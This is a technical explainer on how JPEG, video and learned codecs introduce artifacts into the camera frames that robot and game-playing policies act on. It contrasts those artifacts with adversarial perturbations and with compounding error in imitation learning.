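# Compression artifacts and adversarial noise in the visual inputs of learned agents

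## Agents that act on images, and two ways an image can go wrong

Many robots, vehicles and game-playing programs choose their actions based on camera images or screenshots, which are often compressed first. The usual compression formats are lossy, meaning that they shrink an image by discarding some of its detail. People hardly notice most of the missing detail, but a neural network that steers a machine may depend on it.

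In *Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026) placed three cameras on and around a robot arm at POSTECH, a South Korean university, and had it do chores such as stacking cups and putting a carrot in a drawer. The model that controls the arm runs on a separate server with a powerful graphics processor. A computer next to the robot compresses each 256-by-256-pixel frame and sends it over a network to the server, which returns the next ten movements. The researchers' baseline was JPEG at quality 95 out of 100, the default in the robot software framework ROS 2. This setting uses about 1.9 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for raw colour.

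The arm makes 30 movements a second, and each new frame has a third of a second to arrive. By the paper's calculation, a JPEG frame takes 134 milliseconds on a link of one megabit per second, but 447 milliseconds on a link half as fast, which is too late. Anyone with a slow link, or with hundreds of cameras on a fast one, therefore has a good reason to lower the image quality.

Compression damages a robot's images by accident, but attackers can also alter images on purpose by computing tiny changes that make a network fail. Does accidental damage threaten an agent in the same way as deliberate damage?

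### Policies, observations and rewards

An agent's *policy* is the learned function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. The vocabulary around it comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each time step the world is in some state. The agent receives an *observation* of that state (here, an image), acts, and so moves the world into a new state. It may also collect a *reward*, a number that marks how well it is doing. One run from start to finish is an episode. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, writes the agent's goal as maximizing the expected value of

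$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1},$$

the sum of the rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, where $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less.

In a video game the reward is points. In a robot task it is usually 1 for finishing the job and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the probability of finishing. Experimenters estimate that probability with the *success rate*, the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task.

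The POSTECH arm runs π0.5, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). A VLA is a policy built on a vision-language model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) require a VLA to generate the control commands directly, which excludes systems that only choose among ready-made skills. Google DeepMind built an early example, *RT-2* (2023), by taking models trained on images and text from the web and training them further on robot recordings to output movements as text.

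Kim and colleagues write such a policy as $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}, l, a_{1:t-1})$. The policy $\pi$ draws its next action, $a_t$, given the images so far, $x_{1:t}$, the instruction, $l$, and its earlier actions, $a_{1:t-1}$. Compression replaces each image $x$ with a damaged copy $\hat{x}$ and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

### Spatial frequency

*Spatial frequency* is how quickly brightness varies across an image. For example, a row of four pixels with brightness 10, 10, 20, 20 completes one cycle from dark to light. A row with the same values in the order 10, 20, 10, 20 completes two cycles, the most that four pixels can hold. A clear sky or a blank wall is nearly all low frequency, whereas fine texture and sharp edges include high frequencies.

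The Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a picture contains. For an image $s$ with $I$ rows and $J$ columns, Korkmaz gives it in this form (with $\mathrm{i}$ for the square root of −1, and $m$ and $n$ counting rows and columns):

$$F(u,v) = \frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{m=0}^{I-1}\sum_{n=0}^{J-1} s(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}\,(um/I + vn/J)}$$

$F(u,v)$ is the result of multiplying the picture, pixel by pixel, by a wave that completes $u$ cycles down it and $v$ cycles across it, then averaging. A large result means the picture contains a lot of that wave. $F(0,0)$ is the average brightness. For the row 10, 20, 10, 20, the two-cycle wave gives (10 − 20 + 10 − 20)/4 = −5, and the one-cycle wave gives 0. For the row 10, 10, 20, 20, the two-cycle wave gives 0, and the one-cycle wave accounts for all the variation.

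JPEG and most video formats represent small blocks of the picture with a relative of this transform, the discrete cosine transform, and discard detail by rounding the resulting numbers, usually most coarsely at high frequencies.

### Corruption and attack

A *common corruption* is a degradation, such as blur, sensor noise or compression, that is not targeted at any model. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input that someone computes to make a particular model or class of models fail.

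Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test of the accidental kind for image classifiers. It applies 15 corruptions, JPEG compression among them, at five levels of severity. They also put the difference between the two kinds of damage into two formulas. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. Robustness to corruption is an average:

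$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

the share of correct answers over a set $C$ of corruptions $c$, each weighted by how often it turns up in the world. Adversarial robustness is a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

the share of correct answers under the most harmful change $\delta$ whose size stays below a small budget $b$.

A classifier can do well on average and still fail badly under one carefully chosen change. A worst-case guarantee also doesn't ensure good average performance on compressed images, because it covers only changes within the perturbation budget, and heavy compression can alter pixels by far more than that.

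Korkmaz applies the distinction to agents. An adversarial change depends on both the state and the policy, whereas compression depends only on the state, so an encoder would make the same errors if the policy did not exist. Korkmaz argues that these errors may not be much less harmful than adversarial changes. Game-playing policies are sensitive in a great many directions, and an ordinary process such as compression can alter the image in one of them by chance.

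The effects of noise at different frequencies give some reason to think that compression artifacts and adversarial noise call for different protection. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarizes earlier experiments that added noise to images one frequency at a time. Ordinarily trained classifiers were sensitive to noise at all but the low frequencies. *Adversarial training*, which means training on worst-case perturbations within a size limit, made classifiers sensitive to low-frequency noise instead. These experiments tested networks that label single images, and agents face a further problem.

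### Why a closed loop is different

An agent works in a *closed loop*, where each action changes the next observation, so errors can build up over an episode. A classifier's error on one photograph, by contrast, has no effect on which photograph it receives next. Suppose that compression smears the rim of a cup in the agent's image, and the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and tips the cup over. The policy must then act on a frame showing a tipped cup, which may appear nowhere in the training data.

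Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, fits the expert's action to each recorded observation. Ordinary statistical guarantees assume that the test data come from the same source as the training data, but a cloned policy breaks that assumption as soon as it runs, because its actions determine what it observes next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) works out how badly the policy can perform as a result.

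Let $e$ be the probability that the cloned policy departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert encounters. Let the episode last $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. At each step, the chance of a first slip is about $e$. After a slip, the policy is in situations the expert never visited, where the training data don't show the right action, so the bound assumes the maximum loss at every remaining step. A first slip can happen at any of the $T$ steps and add up to $T$ to the total loss, so the expected extra loss is at most $eT^2$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate this theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and note that the bound is tight, since for some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the episode length.

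The table below shows the growth with small numbers. The third column assumes that slips occur independently and that the first one ruins everything after it. The last column assumes that the agent recovers and that each slip ruins at most three steps.

| Error rate $e$ | Steps $T$ | Steps lost if the first slip is fatal | Bound $eT^2$ | Most steps lost with recovery, $3eT$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
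| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 18.8 | 40 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37.2 | 100 | 3 |

Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss when slips are fatal, and only doubles it when the agent recovers. The first and third rows matter most for compression. Imagine that a lower JPEG quality takes a policy from 99.9% correct actions to 99%. In a table of classification results that drop would attract little attention. Over 100 steps it cuts the chance of an episode without a single slip from 90% to 37%. (The bound of 100 in the third row is the whole episode, and an agent cannot lose more than that. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) accordingly writes the bound as the smaller of $T$ and $eT^2$.)

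*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth. The number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to $T$ if the training loss is suitable, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the policy uses one network at every step. But this guarantee is for a policy that runs in the same environment that produced the demonstrations, so it does not cover a policy trained on clean frames and then fed compressed ones.

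When actions are continuous, such as the joint movements of an arm, the error can grow faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that it can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which it grows like $2^T$ even though the environment responds smoothly to the agent's actions.

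### When feedback lets an agent recover

A closed loop also gives the agent a chance to notice and correct its mistakes. Ross and Bagnell's bound doesn't account for this, but Ross and colleagues give a second bound that does, $uTe$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to $T$. For example, $u$ is small when a gripper drifts slightly in empty air, but not when a cup rolls off the table.

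In the second bound, $e$ is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, including those its mistakes lead to, which a competent expert's demonstrations rarely contain. Ross and colleagues address this with DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which runs the learned policy, asks the expert what to do in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. Recovery therefore requires both a forgiving task and a policy that has learned to correct itself.

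Most current robot policies use *action chunking*. Like the POSTECH arm, they predict several actions from one observation and carry them out without taking a new one. On a set of simulated household tasks called Libero-10, Lazzati and colleagues measured a success rate of 19.8% for policies that chose one action at a time and 88.7% for chunked ones, which suggests that fresh observations don't reliably repair errors. Compounding error explains only part of the gap. Human demonstrators also pause at moments such as grasping a handle, and a policy that acts on the current frame alone has no information about how long the pause has lasted. Still, *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports an average success rate of only 0.5% for plain single-step cloning over 51 manipulation tasks.

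Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested recovery more directly, in simulation. Goyal nudged a robot's action by about as much as its policy typically errs, let the policy choose a new action at every later step, and compared the result with an otherwise identical run without the nudge. Over 24 steps, the gap between the two runs clearly shrank for only 3 to 88 starting points per task, compared with hundreds for which it did not. The gap usually didn't grow out of control either. Replanning often removed the clear growth that appeared when the robot replayed its actions blindly, and even in blind replay the gap tended to open in the first few steps and then level off. A typical small error therefore usually persists without growing out of control. Goyal concludes that designers have to train recovery explicitly, since imitating experts does not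 reliably produce it.

Goyal injected a single error into the action in each run. A compressed camera stream can cause a new error with every frame, and the policy has to rely on the same stream to correct its errors. It can move a misplaced gripper back only if the next frame shows that the gripper is misplaced, and that frame has gone through the same encoder at the same quality. If compression smeared the rim of the cup once, it will probably smear it again a third of a second later. An attacker who can alter every frame can also cause repeated errors and interfere with their correction, and can choose what to hide.

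## How JPEG and video codecs create DCT artifacts

A JPEG encoder follows a fixed procedure that can be worked through by hand on one small block of pixels. It discards information in two steps, by storing colour at a reduced resolution and by rounding the numbers that describe each block. The rounding leaves *DCT artifacts*, the visible and invisible errors in the decoded picture, chiefly block edges, ripples near edges and lost detail. The procedure dates from *Recommendation T.81* (1992), the JPEG standard, which the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, still lists as in force.

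### Colour channels and chroma subsampling

A colour image usually reaches the encoder as red, green and blue values from 0 to 255 for each pixel. The encoder converts them into one brightness channel, Y (luma), and two colour channels, Cb and Cr (chroma), which measure how far the blue and red values depart from the brightness. The specification for the usual file format, *JPEG File Interchange Format, Version 1.02*, gives the conversion:

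$$\begin{aligned} Y &= 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B \\ C_b &= -0.1687R - 0.3313G + 0.5B + 128 \\ C_r &= 0.5R - 0.4187G - 0.0813B + 128 \end{aligned}$$

Every shade of grey has Cb and Cr equal to 128. Apart from rounding to whole numbers, this step loses almost nothing.

*Chroma subsampling* does lose something. The encoder keeps the brightness channel at full resolution and shrinks the two colour channels, because people see fine detail mainly in brightness. Three schemes are common:

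| Scheme | Pixels that share one colour sample | Numbers stored per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 4:4:4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4:2:2 | 2, side by side | 2 |
| 4:2:0 | 4, in a 2-by-2 square | 1.5 |

4:2:0 subsampling halves the data before the encoder rounds any frequencies. Suppose a pure red wire (255, 0, 0), one pixel wide, lies beside a grey of the same brightness (76, 76, 76), so the two differ only in chroma. If they fall in the same 2-by-2 squares, 4:2:0 averages their chroma, and a decoder that repeats the average turns both into the same dull red (166, 38, 38). The boundary between them disappears, though it would have remained if the wire had also been darker or lighter than the grey.

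Raising the JPEG quality does not necessarily prevent chroma subsampling. *jcparam.c* (Lane, Vollbeding and colleagues), a source file in the widely used JPEG library libjpeg-turbo, makes 4:2:0 subsampling the default for colour images, and its quality function changes only the rounding of DCT coefficients.

Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, measured the effect of chroma subsampling separately from JPEG's other losses. They optimized the pixels of a 256-by-256 image so that attaching it to a text question made a small multimodal model answer better, and then damaged the image. JPEG at quality 95 with 4:2:0 chroma subsampling lowered the average accuracy of their three models over five tasks by 5.2, 4.2 and 34.0 percentage points. Subsampling alone lowered it by 4.3, 4.5 and 33.9 points. JPEG at the same quality without subsampling changed each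 model's average by at most 0.3 points. Raising the quality to 100 did not help when subsampling was on.

These images contain computed colour patterns far finer than anything in an ordinary photograph, so a robot's camera frames would probably be degraded much less. But anyone who reports a JPEG quality for an experiment should also report the subsampling scheme, because two files at "quality 95" can differ greatly in colour detail.

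### Blocks and the discrete cosine transform

The encoder next cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 samples and handles every block separately. Under 4:2:0, one block of a colour channel covers 16 by 16 pixels of the picture. The encoder subtracts 128 from each sample, so that values run from −128 to 127, and applies the *discrete cosine transform* (DCT), which writes the block as a weighted sum of 64 cosine patterns. With $f(x,y)$ for the sample in column $x$ and row $y$, both counted from 0 to 7, the weights are

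$$F(u,v) = \frac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16},$$

where $C(0) = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $C$ is 1 otherwise. The coefficient $F(u,v)$ measures a pattern that completes $u/2$ cycles across the block and $v/2$ cycles down it. $F(0,0)$ is eight times the block's average.

The DCT turns a block's 64 samples into 64 coefficients, and the inverse transform recovers the same samples, so the DCT itself loses nothing. Brightness varies slowly in most blocks, so the DCT concentrates nearly all of the content in a few low-frequency coefficients and leaves the rest close to zero. The Fourier transform would do this less well on small blocks because it treats a block as if it repeated endlessly, which creates a false jump where the right edge meets the left edge of the next copy. The DCT avoids this jump by, in effect, continuing each block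 with its mirror image.

Take a block in which all eight rows read 100, 100, 100, 100, 160, 160, 160, 160. It could be the side of a dark cup against a lighter wall. After the subtraction each row is four samples of −28 and four of 32, with an average of 2, so $F(0,0) = 16$. Nothing changes from row to row, so every coefficient with $v > 0$ is zero. For the remaining ones the formula shrinks to

$$F(u,0) = \sqrt{2}\sum_{x=0}^{7} f(x)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}.$$

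At $u = 1$, the cosines over the left half of the row add up to 2.563 and those over the right half to −2.563, so the coefficient is $\sqrt{2} \times (-28 - 32) \times 2.563 = -217.5$. The coefficients at frequencies 3, 5 and 7 are 76.4, −51.0 and 43.3, and those at 2, 4 and 6 are zero. Including the coefficient at $u = 0$, five numbers now describe the whole block, and all five are needed to reproduce its sharp edge.

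### Quantization and the quality setting

*Quantization* rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. The encoder divides by the step $Q(u,v)$ and stores the nearest whole number, and the decoder multiplies it back:

$$F_Q(u,v) = \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right), \qquad \hat F(u,v) = F_Q(u,v)\,Q(u,v).$$

A table of 64 quantization steps, one for each DCT coefficient, controls how much information is lost. The first row of the standard's example luminance table is 16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51, 61, and the table's largest step is 121. The steps generally rise with frequency because they come from experiments on what human viewers notice. ITU offers the tables only as examples that may not suit a given application, and they were not designed for a robot's policy.

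The familiar *JPEG quality* (q), from 1 to 100, is a convention of encoding software that rescales the table. Lane and colleagues compute a percentage $S$ from the quality,

$$S = \begin{cases} 5000/q & q < 50 \\ 200 - 2q & q \ge 50, \end{cases}$$

multiply every entry of the standard table by $S/100$, round to a whole number, and keep the result between 1 and 255. The table below gives the steps for the five coefficients that matter in the cup example.

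| Quality | $S$ | Steps at horizontal frequencies 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10 | 2, 1, 2, 4, 6 |
| 75 | 50 | 8, 6, 8, 20, 31 |
| 50 | 100 | 16, 11, 16, 40, 61 |
| 25 | 200 | 32, 22, 32, 80, 122 |
| 10 | 500 | 80, 55, 80, 200, 255 |

The quality setting determines how wide the quantization steps are, not what percentage of the image survives. Lowering it from 95 to 75 makes the steps roughly five times as wide, while lowering it from 50 to 25 only doubles them. The library's default of 75 halves the steps in the standard table, and ITU notes that the picture is then usually nearly indistinguishable from the source. Viewers usually cannot tell a colour photograph from its JPEG at 1.5 to 2 bits per pixel, and the POSTECH robot's frames, at 1.9, fall within that range.

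At quality 10 the block comes out as follows:

| Horizontal frequency | Coefficient | Step | Stored number | Decoded coefficient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | −16.0 |
| 1 | −217.5 | 55 | −4 | −220 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 76.4 | 80 | 1 | 80 | +3.6 |
| 5 | −51.0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | +51.0 |
| 7 | 43.3 | 255 | 0 | 0 | −43.3 |

### Entropy coding and decoding

*Entropy coding* packs the stored numbers into fewer bits without further loss. The encoder reads the block in a zigzag from low to high frequencies, which gives 0, −4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and then 57 zeros. It records the first number as its difference from the previous block's first number, replaces each run of zeros with a count, and ends the list with a short code that means only zeros follow. It gives shorter codes to more common symbols. The cup block takes about 20 bits, compared with 512 for the raw samples.

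The decoder unpacks the numbers, multiplies them by their steps and applies the inverse DCT. It then adds 128 and clamps anything outside 0 to 255. For this block that amounts to

$$\hat f(x) = 128 + \frac{1}{4\sqrt{2}}\left(-220\cos\frac{(2x+1)\pi}{16} + 80\cos\frac{3(2x+1)\pi}{16}\right).$$

For a colour picture, the decoder also enlarges the chroma channels and converts the picture back to red, green and blue. The standard limits the error in a decoder's arithmetic but does not prescribe each operation, so two correct decoders can give some pixels values that differ by one level.

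| Version of the row | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 100, 100, 100, 100, 160, 160, 160, 160 |
| Quality 95 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 160, 160, 160, 160 |
| Quality 50 | 102, 96, 102, 98, 162, 158, 164, 158 |
| Quality 10 | 102, 93, 93, 113, 143, 163, 163, 154 |

At quality 95, the decoded row matches the original exactly. At quality 50, the edge is still sharp, with a faint ripple of up to four levels on each side. At quality 10, the jump between the two middle pixels falls from 60 levels to 30, and the transition takes four pixels. Compression also adds a ripple that lowers two pixels on the dark side to 93 and raises two on the light side to 163.

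### How large the errors are

Rounding to the nearest multiple of $Q$ moves a coefficient by at most half a step:

$$|\hat F(u,v) - F(u,v)| \le \frac{Q(u,v)}{2}.$$

For the typical size of the error, the usual approximation assumes that a coefficient is equally likely to fall anywhere between two multiples. The error $\epsilon$ is then uniform between $-Q/2$ and $Q/2$, with average zero and variance

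$$\frac{1}{Q}\int_{-Q/2}^{Q/2}\epsilon^2\,d\epsilon = \frac{Q^2}{12}.$$

The DCT preserves total squared error, so the squared errors of the 64 coefficients add up to the same total as those of the 64 pixels before the decoder rounds and clamps them. For the cup block at quality 10, the total is 4,751, or 74 per pixel, which corresponds to a typical error of 8.6 brightness levels. The two coefficients that vanished at frequencies 5 and 7 account for 94% of the total.

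The approximation works when the steps are narrow compared with the spread of the coefficients, and it fails under heavy compression. Most coefficients then lie within half a step of zero, so the encoder rounds them to zero, and the error equals the lost coefficient regardless of the step's width. In the cup block, 59 coefficients were already zero and had no error. Applied to the whole quality-10 table, $Q^2/12$ predicts a typical error of 61 levels per pixel, seven times the true figure. The approximation also fails for a picture previously compressed as a JPEG with the same table and block grid, because its coefficients already lie near multiples of the steps.

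The half-step bound doesn't always hold either, because some encoders save bits by setting small coefficients to zero even when rounding to the nearest multiple would keep them nonzero.

Simulating compression by adding random noise of variance $Q^2/12$ therefore misrepresents both the size and the structure of the errors. JPEG's errors depend on the picture and cluster around edges and textures. Compressing the same block with the same settings always produces the same errors.

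### What the artifacts look like

*Blocking* makes the 8-by-8 grid visible, especially in smooth areas. For example, two neighbouring flat blocks with brightness 132 and 134 have average coefficients of 32 and 48 after the subtraction. With a step of 80, these round to 0 and 80, so the blocks decode to 128 and 138. An imperceptible difference of two levels has become a straight edge ten levels high, at a position set by the grid rather than the scene. A policy that relies on edges to find the side of a table might respond to it.

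*Lost detail* occurs wherever a texture's coefficients stay below half a quantization step, so wood grain, fabric and distant gravel turn smooth. At quality 10, vertical stripes at horizontal frequency 7 vanish unless they vary by more than about 22 levels above and below their average.

*Ringing* is the ripple beside an edge, as in the cup block. A sharp edge is a sum of many cosines whose ripples cancel everywhere except at the edge. When the encoder removes or changes some of these cosines, the ripples no longer cancel. Each cosine spans the whole block, so an edge can disturb any pixel in its block but none outside it.

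*Mosquito noise* is ringing that changes between video frames, so that specks seem to swarm around moving objects. Suppose the cup moves two pixels to the right, so the row becomes six pixels of 100 and two of 160. At quality 10, it decodes to about 94, 103, 109, 104, 100, 114, 146, 175. The third pixel's true value is 100 in both frames, but its decoded value jumps from 93 to 109 because the edge has moved relative to the grid. The cup's surface therefore appears to flicker, and a policy that compares successive frames could mistake the flicker for motion.

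*Colour bleeding* is the spread of an object's colour past its outline. Chroma subsampling starts it by averaging colour over neighbouring pixels, and quantization extends it. The standard chroma table has coarser steps than the luminance table at nearly every frequency. Its steps begin at 17, 18, 24 and 47 and soon reach 99. At quality 10 these become 85, 90, 120, 235 and 255. Since a chroma block covers 16 by 16 pixels under 4:2:0, a colour ripple can reach twice as far as a brightness ripple.

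### Energy removed and energy added

Within each block, JPEG acts roughly like a blur, which removes only high frequencies. The pattern at DCT frequency $u$ completes $u/16$ of a cycle per pixel, so the two coefficients that the cup block lost lie at 5/16 and 7/16, near the maximum of 1/2 that a pixel grid can represent.

The boundaries between blocks have the opposite effect, because heavy compression can add high-frequency energy there. A smooth wall that brightens by one level per pixel from left to right has almost no high-frequency energy. Its coefficient at the lowest horizontal frequency is −18.2 in every block, less than half the step of 55 at quality 10 in magnitude, so each block decodes to a single flat value and the ramp becomes a staircase. If the block averages are preserved, the difference between the ramp and the staircase is a sawtooth that repeats every eight pixels, so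 it can contain only frequencies that are whole multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel. In the Fourier measure used earlier, the sawtooth has strength 1.31 at 1/8 cycle per pixel, 0.71 at 1/4, 0.54 at 3/8 and 0.50 at 1/2.

The peaks at multiples of 1/8 are less distinct in real pictures. Block averages are also rounded, and when the resulting offsets vary randomly from block to block, their energy spreads over other frequencies, mostly below 1/8. The peaks stand out when many neighbouring blocks have similar errors, as in skies, walls and floors.

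### What video codecs change

The simplest way to compress video is to store every frame as a separate JPEG, a format called Motion JPEG. This format wastes bits because successive frames are mostly alike, so modern codecs such as H.264, H.265 and AV1 store mainly the changes between them.

For each block, the encoder searches earlier decoded frames for a region that resembles it and records the displacement, a *motion vector*. The copied region is the prediction. This is *motion compensation*. The encoder subtracts the prediction from the true block, transforms the difference, called the *residual*, with a close relative of the DCT, and quantizes the result. Write $x_t$ for the true frame, $p_t$ for the prediction and $\hat r_t$ for the residual after quantization. The decoder computes

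$$\hat x_t = p_t + \hat r_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat x_t - x_t = \hat r_t - (x_t - p_t).$$

Apart from the effects of later filtering, the error in a frame comes only from rounding its own residual. This error does not accumulate over time, because the encoder predicts from the same decoded frames as the decoder, including their errors.

An error can still persist. Suppose the first frame encodes the cup block as in the quality-10 example and nothing in the scene moves. The next frame's residual has coefficients of 16.0, 2.5, −3.6, −51.0 and 43.3, exactly what the first frame lost. With the same steps, they all round to zero again. The decoder keeps copying the softened, rippled edge until the scene changes, the encoder uses finer steps, or a *key frame* (one coded without reference to any other frame) arrives. Small movements can disappear in the same way. In predicted blocks, H.264's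 reference encoder rounds a coefficient down unless it is at least five-sixths of the way to the next multiple of the step, so a faint object that moves slowly may seem to stand still and then jump.

Lost data does more harm, because when a packet is lost the decoder predicts from a frame that the encoder never had, and the equation above no longer holds. The error carries over from frame to frame, and motion vectors move it across the picture. It usually lasts until the next key frame, although some encoders refresh the picture a strip at a time instead. The popular H.264 encoder x264 allows up to 250 frames between key frames by default. At 30 frames a second, that is more than eight seconds, in which an arm like the one at POSTECH would make 250 movements.

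The codecs also differ from JPEG in their block sizes and in the filters that clean up the decoded frame.

| Codec | Transform sizes | Filters applied to decoded frames |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 8×8 | None in the standard |
| H.264 | 4×4 and 8×8 | Deblocking |
| H.265 | 4×4 to 32×32 | Deblocking, then corrections to groups of pixels |
| AV1 | 4×4 to 64×64, including rectangles | Deblocking, then filters for ringing and lost detail |

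A *deblocking filter* compares the pixels on the two sides of a block boundary. A difference that is small relative to the quantization step probably comes from rounding, so the filter smooths it. A large jump is probably a real edge, and the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter also blurs faint real edges that lie on a boundary. The codec then predicts later frames from the filtered picture.

As a result, heavily compressed H.265 or AV1 video tends to look soft and smeared where JPEG looks blocky. Motion compensation copies any surviving block edges off the grid, so they can appear anywhere in the frame, and the peaks at multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel are a poor guide to video artifacts. JPEG quality settings don't carry over to video either, because H.264 and H.265 set their steps with a *quantization parameter*, where higher numbers mean more loss. The step doubles with every increase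 of six, from about 16 at a setting of 28 to 64 at 40. Testing an agent only on JPEG at various qualities therefore exposes it to the right kind of rounding but to few of the errors that last or move over time.

### Wavelets and learned codecs

JPEG 2000, a later standard that never replaced JPEG, uses a *wavelet transform* instead of a DCT on small blocks. The transform splits the picture into a half-size smooth version and the detail needed to restore it, then repeatedly splits the smooth version in the same way. In the simplest wavelet, the smooth version consists of averages of neighbouring pixels and the detail consists of their differences. JPEG 2000 uses longer, overlapping filters, so no grid can appear unless the encoder divides a large picture into tiles. Rounding the detail still blurs textures and leaves ripples along edges, but these fade with distance from the edge, whereas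 JPEG's stop abruptly at a block boundary.

*Learned codecs* replace the fixed transform with neural networks. One network turns the picture into an array of numbers, which the codec rounds and entropy-codes, and another network rebuilds the picture from them. Training adjusts both networks to minimize

$$R + \lambda D,$$

where $R$ is the number of bits, $D$ is a measure of the damage and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The choice of $D$ shapes the artifacts. If it is squared pixel error, the decoder tends to produce a blur, because an average of the plausible textures is the safest guess. If it rewards realism, the decoder may invent crisp texture that looks right and is wrong, such as a different pattern of leaves or an altered digit on a label.

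Here the half-step bound still limits how far each stored number moves, but it doesn't limit how much the picture changes, because the decoding network can turn a small movement into a large change or into none. Invented detail may also be harder to catch than JPEG's errors, because a person or a policy can learn to recognize blocks and ripples. However, designers can choose $D$ freely, and it need not reflect human vision. Kim and colleagues, for example, train their codec to preserve a robot's actions.

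## Where compression enters an agent's camera pipeline

An image can pass through several encoders between the lens and the policy, and the person who trains the policy may know about only one of them. The camera may compress the image, and so may the software that passes it between programs. Someone may also have compressed the training data months earlier. The table shows the path of a single frame through a typical robot.

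| Stage | What the frame can lose | What a designer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and sensor | Two of the three colour values at each pixel, and detail hidden by blur and noise | Raw sensor data, if the camera exports it |
| Image signal processing | Brightness levels and faint texture | Usually only the finished picture |
| Compression in the camera | Colour resolution and whatever quantization removes | Often the format, seldom the quality |
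| Middleware | More of the same | All settings |
| Decoding | Usually very little | The library and its version |
| Resizing and cropping | Fine detail and the picture's margins | The code |
| Scaling for the network | Almost nothing | The code |

### From the sensor to a finished picture

Most colour sensors have a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, called a Bayer pattern, so each pixel measures only one colour. *Demosaicing* estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Two thirds of the colour values in a full-colour frame are therefore estimates before any codec compresses it.

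Demosaicing is one step of *image signal processing*, which a dedicated chip in the camera (the ISP) usually performs. The ISP also corrects colours and lens distortion and reduces noise. It usually cuts the sensor's 10 or 12 bits per pixel to 8, which is all the ROS plugin for JPEG can handle. Noise reduction and JPEG both remove faint texture, such as the grain of a tabletop, and it is hard to tell afterwards which of them removed it.

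Designers can rarely inspect this stage. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues knew of no phone that gave direct access to its whole ISP pipeline. They also cited reports that two phones of the same model may contain different ISPs. Even a "raw" photograph may have gone through some of the ISP's steps.

Some systems compress the mosaic and demosaic it later. Compressing a mosaic directly is harder because neighbouring pixels measure different colours. A plain red wall, for example, becomes a fine pattern of bright and dark pixels, which JPEG rounds coarsely.

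### Compression on the camera and the link

A camera that records 1920 by 1080 pixels at 30 frames a second in 24-bit colour produces about 1.5 gigabits of uncompressed video a second. A USB 2.0 cable carries at most 0.48 gigabits a second, so many webcams compress the video to Motion JPEG before sending it.

For cameras that output JPEG, the ROS documentation describes a shortcut in which the driver, the program that reads the camera, copies the JPEG data unchanged into a ROS message. There is then no uncompressed stream, and the quality setting in ROS has no effect because ROS did not compress the images. *Compressed Image*, from the camera maker Orbbec, describes support for a similar arrangement, meant to spare the host computer from decoding.

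A driver can also decode the JPEG and publish the result as `image_raw`, the usual name for uncompressed images. The name describes only the message format, so a designer cannot tell from it whether the image was compressed earlier. If the robot then sends the frame over a network, ROS may compress it again.

Sources disagree about the default JPEG quality for that second compression. Kim and colleagues give 95 as the default in ROS 2, but *Camera Data Compression*, part of the robot maker Clearpath's ROS 2 documentation, gives 80. The 80 may be left over from ROS 1. In a bug report about parameter names, the developer bmegli (2023) quotes a ROS 1 page that shows 80 as an example default. The 95 matches the value listed in *Flags used for image file reading and writing*, a reference page for the image library OpenCV. An alternative ROS 2 plugin takes its default from OpenCV, according to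 a comment in *turbojpeg_compressed_publisher.hpp*.

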